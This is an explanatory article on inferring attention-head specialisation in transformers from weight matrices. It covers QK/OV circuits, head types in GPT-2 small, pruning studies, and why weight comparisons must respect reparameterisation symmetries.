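# Inferring what attention heads specialise in from their weight matrices

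## Attention heads and their weight matrices

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and, in a language model, predicts the next one. Nearly all current large language models are transformers. Their characteristic component is the attention layer, which moves information from one position in the text to another. Each layer contains several attention heads, which run in parallel and have their own learned parameters. Researchers studying trained models have found that many heads have recognisable jobs, such as copying names or carrying each word forward to the next position. They have mostly found this by running the models on text and observing what the heads do. But a head's parameters are the same for every text and determine how it responds to any input, which raises the question of how much of its job can be inferred from the parameters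 alone.

### How one head works

Much of the research uses GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. The model first turns each token into a vector of d = 768 numbers, which combines the token's identity with its position. This vector is the initial value of the residual stream, the vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. In each layer, the attention heads add their output to the stream, then a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on each position separately, adds its own. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the vector into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means that token is more likely to come next.

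Each head has four weight matrices. They work in a much smaller space than the residual stream, of d_head = 64 dimensions.

| Matrix | Shape | In GPT-2 small | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| $W_Q$ | d_head × d | 64 × 768 | the query, at the position that attends |
| $W_K$ | d_head × d | 64 × 768 | the key, at each position it may attend to |
| $W_V$ | d_head × d | 64 × 768 | the value, the content to be moved |
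| $W_O$ | d × d_head | 768 × 64 | the output, back at full size |

Leaving aside bias terms, that makes 196,608 numbers per head.

Write $x_i$ for the residual stream at position i. The head computes a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$ at every position. To settle how much position i attends to position j, it takes the dot product of $q_i$ and $k_j$ and divides by the square root of d_head, which is 8 here. The softmax function then exponentiates these scores and divides each by their total, so that they become positive shares that add up to one:

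$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i^T k_j / \sqrt{d_{head}})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i^T k_m / \sqrt{d_{head}})}$$

The sum stops at i because a model of this kind may not use later tokens to predict earlier ones. The grid of shares A is the attention pattern. Finally the head mixes the values in those proportions, multiplies by $W_O$, and adds the result to the residual stream at position i:

$$h_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} v_j$$

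Textbooks usually present the last step differently, stacking the results of all the heads in a layer and multiplying the stack by one large output matrix. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) points out that cutting the large matrix into one block per head gives exactly the same answer. The layer's output is then a sum of separate contributions from each head, so it makes sense to talk about what a single head contributes.

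### From four matrices to two

The same paper simplifies the head further. Substituting the definitions of query and key into the score gives

$$q_i^T k_j = (W_Q x_i)^T (W_K x_j) = x_i^T W_Q^T W_K x_j = x_i^T W_{QK} x_j$$

and substituting the definition of the value into the output gives

$$h_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} W_O W_V x_j = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} W_{OV} x_j$$

A head can be described by two matrices, without separate queries, keys and values. The QK matrix, $W_{QK} = W_Q^T W_K$, scores how strongly one position attends to another, and the OV matrix, $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$, sets what the head writes once it attends somewhere. Both are 768 × 768, but their rank is at most 64 because each is a product that passes through 64 dimensions. Running a model in this form would waste a lot of computation, but the form is better for analysis, partly because many different pairs of $W_Q$ and $W_K$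 have the same product and so give exactly the same head (a reparameterisation symmetry).

Elhage and colleagues use a thought experiment to justify studying the QK and OV matrices separately. They imagine running the model once to record every attention pattern, then running it again with those patterns frozen. In a model with only attention layers, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the tokens, and all information that moves between positions passes through the OV matrices. This ignores layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream before each layer. Most of that operation can be folded into the neighbouring matrices, but a scaling factor that varies with the input remains.

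The split also visibly affects behaviour. What a head writes depends on the token it attends to, and the token it attends from affects only how much it writes. Elhage and colleagues found that if a head in a one-layer model makes "mind" more likely after "keep … in" and "bay" more likely after "keep … at", it must also make "bay" more likely after "keep … in". They call such cases bugs and found many by looking at the weights.

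### A head with small numbers

Take a toy head with d = 4 and d_head = 1, and the sentence "Mary quietly sang". Suppose the four coordinates of the residual stream stand for "name", "verb", "other word" and an empty slot. Then "Mary" is (1, 0, 0, 0), "quietly" is (0, 0, 1, 0) and "sang" is (0, 1, 0, 0). Let the head's matrices be

- $W_Q$ = (0, 2.08, 0, 0)
- $W_K$ = (1, 0, 0, 0)
- $W_V$ = (1, 0, 0, 0)
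- $W_O$ = (0, 0, 0, 5), written as a column

At "sang" the query is 2.08. The keys of the three tokens are 1, 0 and 0, so the scores are 2.08, 0 and 0 (dividing by the square root of d_head, which is 1, leaves them unchanged). Their exponentials are about 8, 1 and 1, and dividing by the total of 10 gives attention of 0.8 to "Mary" and 0.1 to each of the others. The values are also 1, 0 and 0, so their weighted sum is 0.8. Multiplying by $W_O$ gives (0, 0, 0, 4), and the residual stream at "sang" goes from (0, 1, 0, 0) to (0, 1, 0, 4). The verb's position now carries the information that a name came before it, which later layers can use.

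The head also runs at the other positions. "Quietly" has a query of zero, so its scores tie and its attention splits evenly between "Mary" and itself, which puts a meaningless 2.5 in its empty slot. Softmax weights always sum to 1, so a head must attend to something. Elhage and colleagues note that trained heads often work around this by attending to a default token whose value vector is small.

When the matrices are multiplied out, $W_{QK}$ is zero except for a 2.08 in the "verb" row and "name" column, and $W_{OV}$ is zero except for a 5 in the "empty slot" row and "name" column. Anyone who saw those two entries could tell, without running the head on any text, that at a verb it attends to a name and records that the name was there.

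This only works because the coordinates came with labels, which those of a real residual stream don't have. If we rotated the whole space, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, the model would behave identically, so the 317th coordinate of GPT-2 small's residual stream has no particular meaning.

The toy head also shows that the attention pattern changes with the input while the weight matrices stay fixed, so the two should be kept distinct. In "Quietly Mary sang", the attention from "sang" to the three tokens is 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. In "It quietly rained", which contains no name, "rained" attends equally to all three tokens and the head writes nothing. Many papers call the pattern "attention weights", which is misleading because the pattern isn't a parameter. A researcher who tested this head only on sentences without names would conclude that it was useless.

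### Kinds of head

A few types of head recur in this literature. The examples below are heads in GPT-2 small, classified as in *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). L4H11 means head 11 of layer 4, counting both from zero.

- Previous-token heads, which Voita and colleagues had described by 2019, attend from each token to the one just before it and copy information about it forward. Examples are L2H2 and L4H11.
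- Induction heads continue repeated sequences. If A was followed by B earlier in the text and A has just come up again, the head attends to that earlier B and raises its logit. L5H5 and L6H9 do this.
- Duplicate-token heads, such as L0H1 and L3H0, attend from a token to an earlier occurrence of the same token.
- Copying heads raise the logit of whatever token they attend to. Name-mover heads are copying heads that work on names; the main ones are L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0.
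- Suppression heads do the opposite and lower the logit of the token they attend to. GPT-2 small has two prominent ones, L10H7 and L11H10.

Induction heads depend on previous-token heads. When token B follows token A, a previous-token head in an earlier layer has to write "the token before this one was A" at the position of B, and the induction head's key then uses that information. The induction head's own attention pattern doesn't reveal this dependence. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines induction heads purely by what they do on repeated sequences of random tokens. An induction head must attend to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence and make that token a more likely prediction. Random tokens are a good test because the model can't rely on knowing which words usually go together.

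### The IOI task

Checking whether a weights-only method describes heads correctly requires an independent account of what they do. That account usually comes from the indirect object identification (IOI) task, where the model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates and ran GPT-2 small on over 100,000 of them. The model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The average difference was 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1. The task is still in use. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy for the same model, presumably under a stricter rule than ranking the right name above the wrong one.

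The circuit that Wang and colleagues traced has 26 heads in seven classes. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John", while induction heads, with help from previous-token heads, attend to the token after the first "John". Both signal that "John" is a repeat. At the end of the sentence, four S-inhibition heads (S for subject) add this signal to the queries of the name-movers, which then attend less to "John" and more to "Mary", and copy her name to the output. S-inhibition heads are easy to confuse with suppression heads, which the paper calls negative name-movers. S-inhibition heads change where other heads attend, while suppression heads directly lower the right answer's score, perhaps as a hedge against confident mistakes. The seventh class is backup name-movers, which matter mainly when the regular ones are removed.

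### Ablation

Much of the evidence for these roles comes from ablation, which removes a component's output and measures the effect on the model. The crude version sets the output to zero, but zero is an arbitrary value, and later layers may rely on a head's average output as a constant. Wang and colleagues therefore replaced the output with its mean over similar sentences containing three unrelated names, which keeps the grammar but removes the information about which name occurred twice. When they did this to every head outside their circuit at the positions where it acts, the model kept 87% of the logit difference.

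A small effect from ablating a head is weak evidence that the head does nothing, because other heads can compensate. Knocking out all three name-movers lowered the logit difference by only 5%, because the backup heads took over. *Copy Suppression* (2023) describes something similar in the pair of suppression heads. L11H10 has less to suppress once L10H7 has suppressed a predicted token, so it does more when L10H7 is removed.

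The IOI labels are a decent reference but not ground truth. Wang and colleagues searched for sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model differently, and found gaps as large as 87% of the original logit difference, so the circuit is incomplete. The labels also depend slightly on the method. In *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) recomputed the duplicate-token scores and replaced one of the original heads, L0H10, with L0H5, which scored highest. The labels are also based mostly on behaviour, and for lack of time Wang and colleagues did not check whether the duplicate-token heads' QK matrices really match identical tokens.

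### Being different and having a job

Two heads start training from different random numbers, so their matrices differ before either has learned anything. A large distance between their weights therefore shows differentiation, which means only that the heads are or have become different. Specialisation is a stronger claim because it means that a head has an identifiable job and that the model uses it. Several heads can specialise in the same job, as the three main name-mover heads in GPT-2 small do.

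Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, draw a related distinction in a two-layer model. They estimated each head's complexity through training and found that the heads' curves started out alike and then diverged, which they call differentiation. Two induction heads finished with nearly identical values on general text. Their values differed only when the researchers repeated the measurement on computer code, which revealed a specialisation to a kind of data that the first measurement had missed. Ablations were consistent with this, showing that one of the two heads mattered more for punctuation and special characters.

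### The weights-only question

Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, argue for trying to infer from the matrices alone which heads specialise, and in what. A head can behave differently on different inputs, so any test set may miss some of what it does. A thorough survey might mean running the model over its whole training corpus, which takes a lot of compute and is often impossible because the corpus isn't available. Reading the matrices requires no test sentences and no runs of the model, and it covers every head in the same way.

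Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by behaviour rather than by weights because, they wrote, analysing weights gets much more complicated in large models with MLPs. In an attention-only model, one can trace what reaches a head by multiplying matrices. In GPT-2 small, however, nine MLPs have already changed the vectors that reach L9H6, and the head's four matrices do not specify what those vectors look like.

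## Finding specialised heads by behaviour and pruning

Much of the interest in specialised heads goes back to research on machine translation. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) found that a few heads with recognisable functions mattered most to a translation model, and that most of the others could be removed with almost no loss of quality. Their evidence came from attention patterns, layer-wise relevance propagation, and learned gates that switch heads off. They did not compare the heads' weight matrices, so it is a mistake to cite the study as evidence about weights.

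The models translated English into Russian, German or French. A translation transformer has an encoder, which reads the source sentence, and a decoder, which writes the translation one token at a time. Encoder heads can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones, unlike the heads in GPT-2. Most of the analysis concerns the encoder's 48 heads, 8 in each of 6 layers. The training data was 2.5 million sentence pairs per language from WMT, a standard translation collection, plus 6 million English-Russian subtitle pairs from OpenSubtitles.

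### What the heads attended to

Voita and colleagues began by ranking heads by how much they contributed to the model's predictions. Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the logit of the token that the model ranks highest and shares that number out among the neurons that fed into it, in proportion to what each one supplied. It then repeats the process one step further back. If a neuron's value of 3 is the sum of 2 from one input and 1 from another, two thirds of its relevance goes to the first and one third to the second. For a neuron with value u, the rule is

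$$r_u = \sum_{z} \frac{w_{zu}\, u}{\sum_{u'} w_{zu'}\, u'}\, r_z$$

where z runs over the neurons that u feeds into and $w_{zu}$ is the weight of the connection. A head's relevance is the total for its neurons, normalised over the heads in its layer and averaged over all the tokens the model generates on a set of test sentences. Because of that normalisation, the scores can't show whether a head in layer 1 matters more than one in layer 5. The rule also ignores nonlinear activation functions. Weights do enter the calculation, but only multiplied by activations from particular sentences, so this is still a measure of behaviour.

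In every layer a few heads had much more relevance than the rest. They were mostly "confident" heads, meaning that they usually put a large share of their attention on a single token. Voita and colleagues then looked at the attention patterns of the top-ranked heads and defined three roles:

- A positional head puts its largest share of attention on the same relative position at least 90% of the time. In practice this was always the token just before or just after.
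- A syntactic head attends from a word to another word in a particular grammatical relation to it, such as from a verb to its subject. Its accuracy must be at least 10% above a baseline that always picks the most common relative position for that relation.
- A rare-word head attends to the least frequent tokens in the sentence. Every model had one, in the first layer. In the subtitles model, leaving out sentences made up entirely of the 500 commonest tokens, this head picked the rarest token 66% of the time and one of the two rarest 83% of the time.

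The baseline for syntactic heads is necessary because grammar and position go together. An English adjective usually comes right before its noun, so a head that always looked one token ahead would seem to understand adjectives. To score the heads, the researchers ran a parser over held-out sentences and counted how often each head's largest share of attention fell on the right word. These are the accuracies, in per cent, for English to Russian:

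| Relation (from → to) | WMT, best head | WMT, baseline | Subtitles, best head | Subtitles, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb → subject | 45 | 35 | 77 | 45 |
| Subject → verb | 52 | 35 | 70 | 45 |
| Verb → object | 78 | 41 | 61 | 46 |
| Object → verb | 73 | 41 | 84 | 46 |
| Noun → adjective | 74 | 72 | 81 | 80 |
| Adjective → noun | 82 | 72 | 81 | 80 |
| Verb → adverb | 48 | 46 | 38 | 33 |
| Adverb → verb | 52 | 46 | 42 | 33 |

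The evidence is good for subjects and objects but thin for adjectives and adverbs. If "10%" means percentage points, the subject and object heads pass in both domains, and the only other pass is adjective to noun on WMT, by a narrow margin. The verb-to-subject head passes on WMT even though it is wrong more often than right there.

That head does far better on subtitles. Voita and colleagues suggest this is because subtitles contain many more first- and second-person subjects (53% against 9%), so the model has to attend more to which verb form to use. They didn't test this, and the subtitles model also had more than twice as much training data.

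Choosing the roles by looking at the most relevant heads is somewhat circular. A low-ranked head with a definite function that no top-ranked head shared would have been left unlabelled.

### Removing heads with learned gates

The unlabelled heads might still be doing something vital that is hard to describe. To find out, Voita and colleagues attached a gate to each head, a single number $g_h$ that multiplies its output. The output of the layer at position i becomes

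$$\sum_h g_h\, W_O^h \sum_j A^h_{ij}\, W_V^h x_j$$

A gate of 1 leaves the head unchanged, and a gate of 0 has the same effect as replacing its OV matrix with zeros. The gate is the same for every sentence.

Training should then close as many gates as it can without harming the translations. The natural penalty is the number of gates that aren't zero, known as the $L_0$ norm. But a count jumps from one whole number to the next, and gradient descent needs a quantity that changes smoothly. The solution is to make each gate random. For each batch of training sentences, the method draws a number between 0 and 1 from a distribution with a learnable parameter $\phi_h$, stretches the range slightly at both ends, and clips whatever falls outside. If the stretched range runs from −0.1 to 1.1, say, a draw of 0.05 becomes −0.04 and is clipped to exactly 0, a draw of 0.95 becomes 1.04 and is clipped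 to 1, and a draw of 0.5 stays where it is. This is the Hard Concrete distribution. The probability that a gate is exactly zero changes smoothly with $\phi_h$, so the expected number of open gates can stand in for the count:

$$L_C(\phi) = \sum_h \left(1 - P(g_h = 0 \mid \phi_h)\right)$$

The full loss adds this to the ordinary translation loss, where $\theta$ stands for the model's own parameters:

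$$L(\theta, \phi) = L_{xent}(\theta, \phi) + \lambda L_C(\phi)$$

A larger λ closes more gates. Voita and colleagues added the gates to the encoder of a fully trained model, then used this loss to train the gates and continue training the encoder's weights. They froze the decoder so that it couldn't compensate for the lost encoder heads. Almost every gate ended up either open or shut, so the researchers could delete the closed heads at test time.

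On WMT, removing 38 of the 48 encoder heads lowered the BLEU score by 0.15. BLEU rates a translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with a human one, and the full English–Russian model scored 29.6. On subtitles, removing all but 4 heads lowered the score by 0.25. The encoder has 6 layers, so at least two of them had no heads left and no longer moved information between positions.

They also labelled the heads that survived pruning in the subtitles model. With 17 heads left, every role from the earlier analysis was still present. With fewer heads, some roles moved to other heads, and positional heads began to track grammatical relations as well.

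### Does surviving mean specialised?

The pruning results are better evidence that translation needs certain functions than that it needs the particular heads that first performed them. Voita and colleagues conclude that specialised heads are the last to be pruned, and they take this as direct confirmation that those heads are important. But when a gate closed, the remaining encoder heads could change their weights to compensate, so a head that tracks subjects in the 4-head model may not have tracked them in the 48-head model. The drift of roles below 17 heads suggests that some heads did take over functions from others. Freezing the decoder stops functions from moving there, but they can still move between encoder heads.

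The pruned heads may also have been specialised, since several heads in the full model tracked the same grammatical relation, and pruning can remove a duplicate with little loss in performance.

Voita and colleagues extended the gates to the decoder, for 144 heads in total, and then trained new models from scratch with the same number of heads in each layer as the pruned ones. With 58 heads left, the pruned model scored 29.36 BLEU and the new one 28.95. The remaining heads therefore seem to retain something useful from training in the larger model. But the gap was never more than about 0.5 BLEU, so a model trained without the extra heads can perform almost as well.

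Removing heads from a trained model without further training is a cleaner test of the original heads, because the weights don't change. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) did this in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* by setting heads' outputs to zero. In the encoder of a large English–French model, removing a single head made a statistically significant difference to translation quality for only 8 of the 96 heads, and removing four of those eight improved it. They also tried keeping just one head in a layer. This had little effect in most layers, but in the decoder's last layer of attention to the source sentence, it lowered the BLEU score by 13.56 points from 36.05.

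Since heads can have backups, as GPT-2 small's name-movers do, the effects of single removals don't add up. To remove many heads at once, Michel and colleagues scored each one by how sensitive the loss $\mathcal{L}$ is to its gate,

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x \left| \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial g_h} \right|$$

and deleted the lowest-scoring heads first. The absolute value stops a head that helps on some sentences and hurts on others from averaging out to zero. They could remove about 20% of the heads in the translation model before performance dropped sharply. In BERT, a language model from Google that they had fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, they could remove about 40%.

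Those figures are far below 38 out of 48, partly because Michel and colleagues pruned every type of attention, including the decoder's attention to the source, which is sensitive to pruning. But when they pruned only the encoder's heads and kept 20% of them, BLEU still fell by about 6 points, to around 30. Voita and colleagues kept 21% and lost 0.15 points. The comparison is rough because the models and languages differ, but a gap that large suggests that the retraining, the choice of heads or both explain much of the difference.

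Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2021), in *Differentiable Subset Pruning of Transformer Heads*, compared the two approaches on the same models and found that pruning while the weights train worked better than pruning afterwards. They also found that the greedy procedure of Michel and colleagues seriously underestimates how many heads one can remove. It was hard to tune the λ in the earlier method to keep a chosen number of heads. With a method that fixes this number in advance, they removed over 90% of BERT's heads and kept about 80% accuracy on the sentence task.

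If survival reflected specialisation, the same heads should survive each time a model is fine-tuned on the same task and pruned. In *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky (2020) fine-tuned BERT five times on each of nine language tasks, varying the random starting values of the small task-specific layer on top. They then removed heads and MLPs for as long as the model kept 90% of its performance. Agreement between runs on which heads survived was low, with a Fleiss' kappa between 0.15 and 0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Most heads had similarly low importance scores, so the order of their removal was nearly arbitrary. Meaningful attention patterns didn't explain which heads survived, and randomly chosen sets of the same size mostly performed about as well after retraining. This is the strongest evidence against treating survival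 as a sign of specialisation, at least for BERT, whose fine-tuning tasks are much less demanding than translation.

### Redundancy in newer language models

The 2019 claim that one can remove many heads with little loss on a given task has held up well in newer models, but the stronger claim that the removed heads are useless has not.

In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026) froze GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 small with 1,200 heads, and trained only on/off gates for the heads, using Wikipedia text. The gates removed 729 heads, and the model became slightly better at predicting other Wikipedia text, with its perplexity (lower is better) falling from 10.08 to 9.16. Removing 729 random heads instead raised perplexity to about 147. Most of a model's heads can therefore be dropped without retraining, but only if they are chosen carefully. Some of the improvement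 may be adaptation to Wikipedia, since the gates were trained on the same kind of text.

Before pruning, the model could continue 5,540 passages from its training data word for word for 32 tokens. Afterwards it could do this for only 473, a loss that the Wikipedia test doesn't measure. The removed heads were clearly affecting the output, but this doesn't show that they specialised in memorisation, because a single wrong token ends a verbatim copy and almost any disturbance might cause one. Which heads count as redundant depends on the test. When Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro trained the gates on LAMBADA, which tests prediction of a passage's last word, they got a different and smaller set of 558 "redundant" heads.

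A head that can be pruned is redundant only relative to the other heads. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) fitted gates between 0 and 1 to the heads of frozen Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. A gate might stay open because the head is needed or merely because nothing pushed it shut, so they fitted the gates twice from a shared starting point, once with a slight push towards open and once with a slight push towards closed. A head is "facilitating" if its gate stays open both times, "interfering" if its gate closes both times, and "irrelevant" if its gate follows the push. By this measure, about 63% of heads were irrelevant to a set of syntax problems, 65% to common-sense questions and 39% to mathematics.

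Those shares were stable across models, but the heads that made them up changed from run to run. Nam and colleagues repeated the fit ten times with different random seeds. In the 1-billion-parameter model, 72.1% of heads were facilitating for syntax in at least one run, but only 1.2% were in all ten. Mathematics was more consistent, with 38.3% facilitating in every run. They conclude that the models contain several sets of heads that overlap little, each sufficient for the task. Some of the variation could be noise in the fitting, but none of it can come from changes in the heads themselves, because the weights were identical in all ten runs. So if a weights-only method assigns a clear job to a head that pruning classifies as irrelevant, both results may be right. *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?* (2026) applies the same classification to overconfident errors.

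It's less clear where the spare heads are. *High-Layer Attention Pruning with Rescaling* (2025) targets the upper layers of language models. *Where does In-context Translation Happen in Large Language Models* (2024), which used gates like those of Voita and colleagues, found about 10% of heads redundant for translation. These were mostly in the later layers of GPTNeo but spread throughout BLOOM. No settled account explains why training leaves spare heads. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (Adler, 2025) argues that duplicates may reduce noise, but in the simplified model of *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026), redundant heads add noise.

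Some heads do very little on a particular input, often because they put most of their attention on a default token with a small value vector, usually the first in the text. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) calls such heads "dumping grounds" for surplus attention and proposes them as an explanation of redundancy. In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 12 ways of spotting inactive heads in 14 models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families. They chose which heads to set to zero separately for each input. On average, they could zero more than 12% of heads while keeping accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, within 1% of the original.

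The most reliable sign that a head was inactive was the size of its output compared with others in its layer. Looking only for attention to the first token missed inactive heads that made up more than 7% of the total. A head can spread its attention over many tokens and still output almost nothing if their value vectors are all small, and its attention pattern alone wouldn't show this.

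## Why raw weight matrices cannot be compared directly

Attention patterns and pruning both describe heads by their effects. Measuring the distance between two heads' query matrices, entry by entry, fails as a way to compare their parameters because many different sets of matrices give exactly the same head. The entries depend partly on an arbitrary choice of coordinates inside the head.

### Different weights, same head

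Take any invertible 64 × 64 matrix A. Replace $W_Q$ with $A W_Q$ and $W_K$ with $A^{-T} W_K$, where $A^{-T}$ is the inverse of A's transpose. The QK matrix becomes

$$(A W_Q)^T (A^{-T} W_K) = W_Q^T A^T A^{-T} W_K = W_Q^T W_K$$

so every attention score stays the same. If A doubles the queries, for example, $A^{-T}$ halves the keys. A can also reorder the head's 64 internal coordinates, rotate them or mix them in any other reversible way. The value and output matrices have the same freedom, with any invertible matrix B:

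$$(W_O B^{-1})(B W_V) = W_O W_V$$

The order of the heads within a layer is also arbitrary, because the layer adds up their outputs. There is therefore no reason to expect L4H11 in one model to resemble L4H11 in another trained from different random weights.

*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) lists all of these changes among the known symmetries of neural networks. A single attention layer has essentially no others. According to a theorem in *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026), if every weight matrix has full rank and no two heads in a layer have the same QK matrix, then any two layers that compute the same function differ only by these changes. Nearly all possible weights meet both conditions. The second is needed because two heads with identical attention patterns could trade parts of their OV matrices without changing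 the layer's output.

In GPT-2 small, A has 64² = 4,096 free entries, while a head's query and key matrices together have 2 × 64 × 768 = 98,304 parameters. About 4% of the degrees of freedom in those parameters therefore have no effect on what the head computes. The figures are the same for the value and output matrices. *Multi-Head Self Attention Is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (Morrow, 2026) derives the general share, $d_{head}/2d$. With H heads of the usual size d/H, this share is 1/(2H), which is half for a layer with a single full-size head and one twenty-fourth for a layer with 12 heads.

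The matrix $A$ can change every entry of $W_Q$ at once and turn $W_Q$ into any matrix whose 64 rows span the same space. A share of 4% therefore doesn't mean that the other 96% of the entries are safe to compare.

Nor does training settle on a standard choice of A. The loss depends on $W_Q$ and $W_K$ only through their product, so its gradient never points in a direction that leaves the product unchanged. Morrow shows that under idealised gradient descent, with infinitely small steps, the matrix

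$$W_Q W_Q^T - W_K W_K^T$$

keeps the value it had at random initialisation. In a small character-level model trained on Shakespeare, plain gradient descent did keep the size of this matrix constant, while AdamW, the usual optimiser for language models, did not. Morrow also tried resetting each head to a standard form every 200 steps, which made no difference to the overall loss. A head's internal coordinates thus depend on its random start and on the optimiser, and they have no bearing on its job.

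### Two identical heads that look unrelated

A small example shows how badly an entrywise comparison can go wrong. Let d = 3 and d_head = 2, and give the first head the matrices

$$W_Q = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_K = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 1 \\ 2 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

For the second head, rotate both by 90 degrees. The matrix $A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$ does this, and since it is a rotation, $A^{-T}$ is the same as A. The second head's matrices are

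$$W_Q' = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 & -1 \\ 1 & 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_K' = \begin{pmatrix} -2 & -1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

To get the entrywise cosine of the two query matrices, multiply matching entries, add up the results and divide by the matrices' norms. The top rows contribute −2 and the bottom rows contribute 2, so the cosine is 0, which would normally mean that the matrices have nothing in common. The key matrices also have a cosine of 0. Yet both heads have the same QK matrix:

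$$W_Q^T W_K = W_Q'^T W_K' = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 1 \\ 4 & 1 & 2 \\ 2 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The zero doesn't depend on the numbers chosen. With d_head = 2, rotating any query matrix by an angle θ gives it an entrywise cosine of exactly cos θ with the original. A half turn would give −1, making two identical heads look like exact opposites. With d_head = 64, a random rotation nearly always gives a cosine close to 0.

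Cordonnier, Loukas and Jaggi (2020), in *Multi-Head Attention*, use the same kind of rotated pair to warn against comparing query matrices directly. The warning is right, but they are wrong to add that the two matrices can have orthogonal column spaces and that placing them side by side can give a matrix of full rank. Their $W_Q$ is the transpose of the one used here, so their column space is the row space in this example. Rotation only recombines the rows, so the second head's rows, (0, −1, −1) and (1, 2, 0), lie in the same plane as the first head's, and stacking all four gives a matrix of rank 2. Comparing subspaces works where comparing entries fails, because the rotation changes the entries but not the subspace the rows span.

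### What to compare instead

A sound comparison has to give the same answer whatever A and B happen to be. Researchers have several options:

- The products $W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$ don't change under any A or B. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, treat them as the standard description of a head. To match heads between two models, they add the squared Frobenius distance between the QK matrices to that between the OV matrices. (The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries.)
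- The singular values of the products are also fixed. A singular value decomposition (SVD) splits $W_{QK}$ into at most 64 terms of the form $\sigma u v^T$, each pairing a direction u on the query side with a direction v on the key side, with strength σ. Both heads in the example have singular values of 5.16 and 1.16. These numbers describe how a head spreads its capacity but contain nothing about the directions, so heads that look for entirely different things can have the same ones.
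- The subspaces that the matrices span don't change either. The rows of $W_Q$ span the part of the residual stream that affects the query, and the columns of $W_O$ span the part that the head can write to. The Projection Kernel of Yamagiwa and colleagues measures the overlap between two such subspaces. A subspace contains no information about strength or about which queries go with which keys.
- Raw matrices become comparable once one head has been rotated to fit the other as closely as possible, a procedure known as Procrustes alignment.

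Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, adds the eigenvalues of the QK matrix and the norm of $W_{QK} W_{OV} - W_{OV} W_{QK}$, which measures how much the product of the two matrices depends on their order.

Comparing products is less expensive than it looks. A QK matrix in GPT-2 small has 589,824 entries, but there is no need to compute them. The sum of the products of matching entries in two heads' QK matrices, which is what a cosine requires, equals

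$$\mathrm{tr}\left( (W_Q W_Q'^T)(W_K' W_K^T) \right)$$

and both brackets are only 64 × 64.

Procrustes alignment takes more explaining. Put a head's query and key matrices side by side to form a 64 × 1,536 matrix, X for the first head and Y for the second. The task is to find the rotation or reflection R that minimises

$$\|X - RY\|_F^2 = \|X\|_F^2 + \|Y\|_F^2 - 2\,\mathrm{tr}(R^T X Y^T)$$

R affects only the last term, so the best R is the one that makes that trace as large as possible. If the SVD of $XY^T$ is $U \Sigma V^T$, the answer is $R = U V^T$. In the example,

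$$XY^T = \begin{pmatrix} -4 & 7 \\ -7 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad R = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The rotation R turns the second head back by 90 degrees, which reduces the distance between the two heads to zero. We have to apply the same R to the query and key matrices. If we aligned the query matrices with one rotation and the key matrices with another, two heads could appear identical even though their QK matrices differed.

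A rotation can't undo stretching, so a head with its queries doubled and its keys halved would still look different from the original after alignment. One remedy is to put both heads into a balanced form first, as Morrow does. If the SVD of the QK matrix, with only the 64 nonzero terms kept, is $U \Sigma V^T$, then setting $W_Q = \Sigma^{1/2} U^T$ and $W_K = \Sigma^{1/2} V^T$ gives the same product and splits the scale evenly between queries and keys. Two balanced heads with the same QK matrix can differ only by a rotation or reflection, which Procrustes alignment removes.

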